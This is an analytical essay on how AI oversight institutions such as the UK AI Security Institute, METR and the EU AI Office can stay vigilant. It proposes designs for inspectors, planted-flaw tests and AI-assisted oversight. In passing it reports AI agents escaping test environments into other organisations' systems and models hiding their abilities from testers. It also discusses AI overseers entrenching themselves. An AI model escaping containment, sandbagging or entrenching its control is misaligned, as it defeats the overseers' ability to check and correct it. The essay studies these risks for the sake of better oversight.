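| US CAISI | Commerce Department's decision | Yearly appropriations | Testing models that developers agree to share |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and the AI Act | EU budget | Fines and limits on sale, through the Commission |
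| METR | Agreements with developers | Donations | Publishing what it finds |

### Charters that are easy to change

A British minister could close or redirect the AI Security Institute without asking Parliament to repeal anything. On November 30, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four principles, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes only asking the companies to be transparent and offering the institute's help in evaluating their models.

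The institute has influence despite its weak legal position. Its directors wrote to Burnham the day before the announcement to warn him about the growing risks, and he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But that influence depends on who is prime minister. Chinese censors could also report directly to the emperor, but this helped little when he didn't want to listen.

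CAISI's mission changed less than five months after a new president took office. It also has to defend American companies abroad, so one office handles both promotion and oversight, as the old Atomic Energy Commission did. The European AI Office has a milder version of the same conflict, because it also promotes the use and development of AI in Europe.

The EU has the strongest oversight powers, but they may not cover AI that is still being tested. In 2026, AI agents from several developers escaped from test environments and got into other organizations' computer systems. Reuters cited a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like the ones the agents escaped from. If they are right, the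 Act regulates AI mainly as a product for sale, even though some of the danger now arises before a product exists.

METR's position is weaker still. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

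Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, because Anthropic can send METR's reviewers home, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. METR's published reviews offer some evidence on the separate question of whether its social ties have made it lenient.

### Money that arrived after the alarm

Funding is growing quickly. The British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). METR reported in August that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. By contrast, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024.

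The British money came after security incidents had raised concern about AI safety, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. That fits Reichman's curve, in which funders pay while a danger is visible. It gives little indication of whether they would still pay after ten years without an incident, and none of the four bodies appears to have an endowment or a dedicated tax to fund it through such a period.

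METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment of the company, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. This avoids the conflict of interest at the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from banks that could switch to another regulator. But METR still needs access that only Anthropic can give.

More money won't quickly produce more evaluators. METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

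### What outside evaluators may publish

In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim (METR 2026). Its decision to publish that conclusion is strong evidence that it was not too close to Anthropic to criticize it.

Anthropic's terms for such reviews have varied. The company had the right to veto publication of one that METR published on October 20, or to redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report and called their work relatively lightweight.

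Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, announced better terms. Six METR staff would have access to Anthropic's offices and internal tools, much like employees. Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports and limited its redactions to narrow categories set in advance. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

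But when METR published its largest assessment three weeks later, the terms let Anthropic redact anything not already public. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate worry because publishing it could add to the danger. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know its conclusions but can't check how it reached them.

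Access was still useful, because only someone who had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report could have told the public how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

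In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR had already run a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Using the same evaluator at several companies makes it possible to compare them, but any blind spot the evaluator has will affect them all.

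### Do developers keep to their own limits?

AI developers wrote most of the limits that apply to them. A company's safety framework lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. The company usually also decides whether a model has crossed a limit. NASA's managers likewise set the limit for O-ring damage, judged whether damage had crossed it, and reset it.

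Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are vulnerable to the same drift, which they trace to four conditions. Competition puts pressure on staff to release models quickly. Each release that goes well seems to prove that the last standard was strict enough. Safety findings can get stuck between teams and never reach the people who make decisions. And overseers depend on developers for expertise. They argue that each historical case they studied had one dominant problem, while AI companies have all four at once.

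The paper offers little direct evidence that drift is happening. *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX were chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can't show how often such conditions lead to disaster. The paper acknowledges that researchers' resignations and repeated changes to safety frameworks could also mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions. AI companies discuss these risks far more openly than Boeing or NASA did at a similar stage.

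Barkett and colleagues propose a test that could show whether companies change their frameworks because they are learning or because deviance is becoming normal. Learning should lead to changes that follow new safety information and make the limits more precise or stricter, while normalized deviance should lead to changes that follow competitors' moves and loosen the limits.

AI companies' revisions to their safety policies have been mixed so far. In April 2025 OpenAI added research on models that hide their abilities, but it also allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The next month Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude the most sophisticated insiders, about a week before releasing the first model that had to meet it. In September Google DeepMind added limits on manipulation and on models that might resist human control.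 In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, partly because competitors would carry on. In the same revision, it introduced the regular risk reports that METR later criticized.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's dropped promise look like responses to competition, while Google DeepMind's additions look more like learning. A proper study would need every revision, and even then timing alone would prove little. If rivals together release two notable models a month at random times, about 86 percent of dates fall within 30 days after a release, so almost any revision would seem to follow a competitor's move. The sample would also be small. If seven out of ten revisions came closer to a competitor's move than to a safety finding, chance alone would produce seven or more about 17 percent of the time.

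A better test would have people judge whether each change was looser or stricter without knowing its date or the company. They could then compare the changes with a list of incidents and research findings that someone else had drawn up in advance.

How companies act on their limits tells us more than how they word them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI gave up a release in a very competitive market, whereas NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings. This is good evidence that a company can keep to its own limits. But a decision to stretch a limit and release a model, unlike a decision to hold one back, may never become public.

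Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after the year's incidents, which also looks like learning.

A limit is harder to enforce when people disagree about whether it has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The measurements are too uncertain to settle the question. In November, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. A limit set near two would be impossible to enforce unless the rules specified who gets the benefit of the doubt.

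On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

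Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dispute may discourage others from speaking up. An AI researcher who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed has a stronger reason to stay quiet than the Boeing employees who kept their worries from the FAA.

### Standards that age faster than staff

An AI evaluator's tests may be out of date within a year, whereas a dike inspector in 1700 could use much the same methods throughout a career. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track are also getting harder to measure.

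If new models make a set of tests obsolete after a year, the institution has to replace its tests 20 times in a 20-year work generation. An inspectorate that changed its methods once per work generation would take 400 years to go through as many changes.

Findings go out of date as well. On November 9, 2026, METR published its conclusions about a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in text that Anthropic had been able to review and edit. The delay was about seven weeks, which would be quick for most inspectorates. But according to METR (2026), the observations dated from September 23, and METR had since published an assessment based on much more internal information.

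The institution therefore needs to remember the reasons behind its old tests more than the tests themselves, including what harm each one was meant to detect and how staff found out that it had stopped working. Without that record, new staff may design a test that fails in the same way. The bodies are too young to judge how well they keep such records, but the American institute's experience shows how quickly a new government can redirect the staff who hold this knowledge.

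The methods used to oversee AI may also become less effective. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes from a literature review and 25 expert interviews that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken, and that some of this weakening could go unnoticed.

### Who tests the evaluators?

An evaluator who finds nothing wrong with a model may have missed something. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. AI evaluators often have to invent the rules as they work, unlike accountants, who check a company's books against agreed rules.

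Injected tests can at least show whether evaluators find a problem that was deliberately planted. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could use the model but not see its inner workings or training data, failed. In a similar exercise at the British institute, the testers could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities.

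These were research projects, not regular checks on the people who evaluate real models. None of the four bodies seems to publish the share of planted problems its evaluators miss. Without that figure, the public can't tell whether a body's evaluators are still vigilant.

### A design for one AI oversight body

This design is for a national body of about 150 staff in a country with several leading developers. Thirty would be resident inspectors, with six at each of five developers. Anthropic has admitted six people from METR. The other staff would build tests, investigate incidents and check the inspectors' work. If each staff member cost $1 million a year, including computing, the budget would be $150 million.

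| Feature | Precedent | What is a guess |
|---|---|---|
| A legal right to examine models and internal data, before release as well as after | Nuclear inspectors; in part, the EU's powers | Whether inspectors can keep up with development |
| Power to halt training or release for 90 days | Regulators grounding the 737 MAX | The number of days |
| Seven board members with single, staggered 14-year terms | Governors of the US Federal Reserve | Whether members' knowledge would last that long |
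| Resident inspectors who change developers every three years | The seven-year limit for US nuclear inspectors | The shorter period |
| A fee on each developer, based on its spending on computing | US nuclear licensing fees | Computing as the measure |
| A one-year reserve, and an endowed team of ten that only watches and warns | Endowed charities and universities | Whether so small a team could stay expert |
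| Reports that the body publishes itself, with a judge to settle disputes over redactions | US crash investigators | Whether a judge could weigh the risk of helping rivals |
| A right for developers' employees to talk to inspectors in confidence | Aviation's no-fault reporting system | Whether staff would trust it |
| Exceptions that expire, with outsiders deciding on renewals | Airlines' time limits on flying with broken equipment | Deadlines for AI |
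| Tests that expire after a year unless staff show that they still work | None | The whole idea |
| A model with a planted flaw every month | Fake weapons in airport X-rays | Whether planted flaws resemble real ones |
| A second body abroad with its own access and power to halt | Italian health offices, aviation regulators | Whether governments would share the access |

The halt is 90 days instead of 60 because METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Inspectors already inside the company should be faster, but a halt that ends before they finish would be of little use. Elected officials could end the halt early if they published their reasons.

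The charter should also require inspectors who can't rule out that a model has crossed a limit to treat the limit as crossed until the developer shows otherwise. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar rule for gradual releases, where a company must produce evidence that each new stage is safe before moving to it. The rule will sometimes delay harmless models. Thalidomide is the best argument for accepting those delays, though nobody has tried the rule on AI.

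Planting a flaw every month would reveal a complete lapse fairly quickly. If a team normally catches three-quarters of the flaws, it has a 1 in 64 chance of missing any given three in a row, so three straight misses should prompt an outside investigation. A gradual decline would be much harder to measure. A team that missed three of 12 flaws in a year could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent, and by the time more results came in, both the models and the tests would have changed. AI systems could run many more tests, if people could trust them to do it.

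The expiring tests are the most speculative feature. An old test may still reveal that a developer has neglected a basic safeguard, so the body should keep retired tests and occasionally run them again. It would also need a rule for when a test has expired and nobody has a replacement. The safest rule would bar developers from releasing models with the abilities that the missing test was meant to check. That would give developers a reason to help build the next test, but also to press for an easy one, so the residents who work alongside them every day should not be the ones who approve new tests.

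## Handing long-term oversight to AI systems

People run every institution discussed so far, and people retire, forget and get used to breaking rules. AI systems might avoid much of this. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep institutions faithful to their purpose for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The purpose could be almost anything, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons or keeping future governments democratic. They claim only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will or should build one.

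### How the institution would keep its purpose

A charter runs to a few pages, so later readers have to guess what its founders would have thought about situations they never imagined. Founders with AGI could discuss hard cases with an AI system until it understood what the institution was for, then save the whole system so that later generations could question it.

Error correction can repair the damage when disks fail. In the simplest method, a computer keeps three copies of every bit and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that at least two go wrong is about three in a trillion. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies in many distant places.

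Even if an AI system's original version is stored perfectly, the working copy will change because it has to learn. An AI that has inspected reactors for 50 years will have picked up facts and habits, some of which may have changed its goals. Finnveden and colleagues can't rule this out, since an AI system's goals may be as mixed up with the rest of its thinking as a person's seem to be. They suggest several ways to contain these changes.

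Operators could often reset an AI system to a state they have tested thoroughly. An AI inspector that had been reset would judge a damaged O-ring by the original limit, whereas NASA's engineers slowly got used to the damage. Some jobs need long experience, so systems doing them would work under supervisors that had changed less and could block any catastrophic action.

For a new or especially important decision, operators could start up and consult an unaltered copy of the original system. If someone had saved a copy of a tuberculosis director's mind in 1938 and consulted it in 1970 about closing the sanatoriums, the copy would first have had to learn about antibiotics, and whoever explained them could have slanted its answer. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore brief several copies differently, for example by giving them the arguments in different orders, and have them compare conclusions.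 If the answer depended on the order, something would be wrong with the process.

Some drift would be random, and a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds could cancel it out.

A cautious institution could also keep its AI systems away from ideas that tend to change their goals. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical and technological progress so that it never faced a situation its founders hadn't foreseen. An institution that oversees a fast-changing technology could avoid such situations only by stopping the technology's development.

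### What has to be true first

The argument assumes that people have solved alignment, meaning they can build a system that reliably pursues the goal they intend. Finnveden and colleagues suspect this is achievable with enough time and effort, and they point out that their institution needs to solve only an easier version of the problem. Its AI could be only about as capable as people. It could also be slow and expensive, if the institution were powerful enough to prevent the use of faster rivals.

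Nobody has solved even the easier version yet. The British institute's testers could not reliably spot models that were hiding their abilities, and any flaw the original testers missed would come back with every reset.

For the longest spans, the argument also assumes that the institution has military and economic power that no rival can challenge. Otherwise an invasion, a revolution or an ordinary act of parliament could end it. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that such an institution would have the resources to assign an AI system to watch every person on Earth, though they expect much less surveillance would be enough.

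No flood board or nuclear inspectorate has anything like that power, and few people would want one to. A legislature that can abolish a human-run inspectorate can also abolish an automated one. For an ordinary safety institution, then, the argument supports the more modest hope that its AI staff would stay faithful for as long as a government kept them running.

### Nine votes and one shared flaw

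Voting can make a group far more reliable than its members if their mistakes are independent. For example, nine copies of an AI system might judge whether a reactor is safe to restart, each with a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only when at least five copies are. The chance of exactly *k* errors is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of nine, multiplied by 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(9−*k*). Adding these up for *k* from five to nine gives 0.003 percent, or about one decision in 30,000.

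Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that a flaw shared by all nine makes them all wrong at once. The majority then errs about 1 percent of the time (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00003), roughly 300 times as often as it would without the shared flaw. Using 99 copies would not help, because the extra copies would have the same flaw. Human overseers can also all fail for the same reason, which limits the benefit of adding more of them, but people at least differ in upbringing and training.

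A 1 percent chance of a shared error may be too low an estimate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent as a panel.

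Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges at the same correlation can't raise the number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

People often disagree about Kohli's questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But newer, more accurate models also share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

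Mixing different kinds of model helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the number of effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 and accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The original three models alone were still more accurate, at 93.3 percent.

These experiments measured errors of judgment, and nobody knows whether AI systems' drift from their purpose would be similarly correlated. Finnveden and colleagues rely on voting only to cancel random drift. They would look for systematic flaws by testing systems in simulated crises and examining their internal workings. The institution's reliability would therefore depend much more on those tests than on the number of voters.

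### Which kinds of decay this would stop

Each mechanism could prevent one of the ways human institutions lose vigilance, but someone could still cause a lapse.

| Mechanism | Decay it could stop | Who could still cause a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Error-corrected storage | Lost records and forgotten reasons | Whoever pays for the computers or chooses what to record |
| Frequent resets | Gradual loosening of standards | Whoever decides which version to restore |
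| Consulting unaltered copies | Slow reinterpretation of the purpose | Whoever writes the briefing |
| Majority votes | Random mistakes | Whoever trains the system behind all the votes |

AI inspectors would also have no neighbors to please and no hope of a job in the industry, which removes two common causes of capture. They need not tire during a long watch the way Mackworth's volunteers did.

None of these mechanisms prevents a budget cut. New York's funders could have cut a flawless AI tuberculosis program as easily as they cut the human one, and the same record-low case counts would have seemed to justify it. An automated program might be cheap enough to escape the cuts, but its faithfulness to its purpose would not protect it.

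Updates are another weak point. An institution that oversees AI has to change its methods constantly, and someone must approve each new version of its own system. If it updates once a year and each update has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the institution's purpose intact, the purpose has an 82 percent chance of surviving 200 years. At 99 percent per update, that chance falls to 13 percent. Perfect storage therefore helps more with a danger that hardly changes, such as buried waste, than with one that changes every few months.

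### Locking in a mistake

If an institution never drifts, it won't drift away from its mistakes either. Finnveden and colleagues discuss this danger as lock-in, which happens when the range of likely long-run outcomes for some important feature of the world narrows greatly and stays narrow.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a government might deliberately hand enforcement of a constitution to an AGI. The government would train the AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, and would give it authority over military and police robots. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later systems still had that goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. One country could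 do this without a world government, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's systems would enforce.

Madison owned slaves, so an AI system that reasoned as he did might have judged abolition poorly. Death has so far limited how long any generation's values could rule, and MacAskill worries that AI could remove that limit. Safety rules can also be wrong. Congress took 38 years to exempt pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, and a system built to enforce the clause forever might still be rejecting harmless food.

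Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop others from locking in something worse. Allowing these exceptions fits the earlier advice to entrench a charter's purpose and leave its methods open. Part of the problem remains, because the system would have to judge whether a vote had been fair, and its idea of fairness would itself be locked in.

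### Control by whoever writes the instructions

A regime can seldom be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters. That loyalty helps when the instructions are good, but when they are bad, disloyal staff sometimes protect the public.

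Suppose a minister tells 20 inspectors to ignore a favored company's violations, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the order. The chance that at least one exposes it is 88 percent. If the inspectors are AI systems built to obey the minister, the chance is zero. Human staff don't always act independently, though. At Malmstrom, dozens of missile officers either cheated or kept quiet about it.

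The system could be aligned with the charter instead of the minister, so that it refuses improper orders. But then officials may find it hard to correct the system when it misreads the charter. As a compromise, the system could refuse an order and publish its refusal, but a court and the legislature could together overrule it. Changes to its basic instructions could require the same two approvals, and all of them should be public. The court and the legislature could still misuse these powers, but they would have to do so together and publicly.

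### Losing the human ability to check

If AI does the work for long enough, people may no longer be able to tell whether the work is good. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4 percent among the 648 patients examined on days when the AI was switched off.

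The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but their workload also grew. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload could have affected the results. Lost skill alone would also be an odd explanation, because even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it arrived.

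A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors followed through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, and chance could easily explain the difference. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

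These studies lasted months or a few years, and all the doctors had already learned to work without AI. But in an institution meant to last for centuries, everyone who had done the job unaided would have retired within two working generations, and their successors might never have learned to do it that way.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models this loss for whole governments. In the model, an institution loses up to 8 percent of its capacity to challenge the AI each year by delegating decisions to it, and another 9 percent by leaving that capacity unused. Falling capacity leads to more delegation, which lowers capacity further. At those rates, institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, about one work generation. Other rates that Sahoo considers plausible give a range of 8 to 50 years.

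The main equation in Sahoo's model has no term for training or rebuilding, so capacity can never rise. The decline at every rate tested therefore doesn't show that the result is robust, though Sahoo treats it as if it does. The evidence for the rates is also weak. One source for the decay of professional skills, "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory," is about short-term memory and argues against decay over time. In a check against US budgets, Sahoo treats $150 billion as about 86 percent of federal spending in 2007, when the total was about $2.7 trillion. The model illustrates how a loss of capacity could cause further loss, but its dates are no use for planning.

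Such a loss would be harmful because it would slow recovery from lapses. A human institution that stays alert for 30 years at a time and then lapses for five is off guard 14 percent of the time (5/35). If an AI institution stayed alert for 1,000 years on average, but its lapses lasted 200 years because nobody could notice them, it would be off guard 17 percent of the time (200/1,200), even though it lapsed far less often.

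### Three ways to divide the work

Full delegation is most attractive where people are too slow or a lapse of a few days could be fatal, since no human agency comes close to being that fast or reliable. It also carries the most risk, because a flaw shared by the AI systems could go unnoticed for generations. A government could limit the damage by delegating only the power to stop an activity. For example, an AI monitor might be able to pause a dangerous experiment that only people could restart. A mistaken pause would delay the experiment, and any threat the monitor missed would go unstopped.

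When AI assists people, they still make the decisions and practice the skills behind them. A European transplant society recommends regular "AI-off" practice for doctors in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. Practice alone may not be enough, since the Polish doctors did nearly half their procedures without AI and their detection rate still fell. An institution should use injected tests to measure how well its staff perform without AI, and give them longer periods without it if their scores drop.

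Human inspectors also need to reach their own conclusions before they see the AI system's. Suppose the system misses 5 percent of threats and an unaided inspector would catch 80 percent of those. If the inspector checks everything independently, together they miss 1 percent of threats. If the inspector looks only at what the system flags, the inspection catches no additional threats and they still miss 5 percent.

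If an AI system's mandate expires unless renewed, people have a regular chance to take the work back. If renewal failed, only the system's authority would expire, and human staff would take over its work. This would answer the earlier objection to sunset clauses, that a failed renewal leaves the public unprotected, but only if the staff had kept the skills to do the work.

The value of renewal depends on how reliably each review finds flaws. If reviews take place every ten years and each has an even chance of finding a serious flaw, a flaw present from the start lasts 20 years on average. If the chance is one in ten, the average is 100 years.

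Reviews may also become a formality. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity," in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Five such steps would keep them in power for 310 years. An AI overseer or its operators could entrench themselves in a similar way if each term gave them more control over the evidence and weakened the human alternative.

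For now, the most defensible arrangement is to let AI systems assist under a mandate that expires, and to keep human staff who can do the essential work alone. This is expensive, because the institution has to pay people to practice work that a machine does faster. Before each renewal, those staff should run the institution without the AI system for a few weeks, during which they face tests that neither the system's operators nor its developer designed. If they can't, the legislature should shorten the next mandate and pay for retraining before it gives the system any more responsibility.
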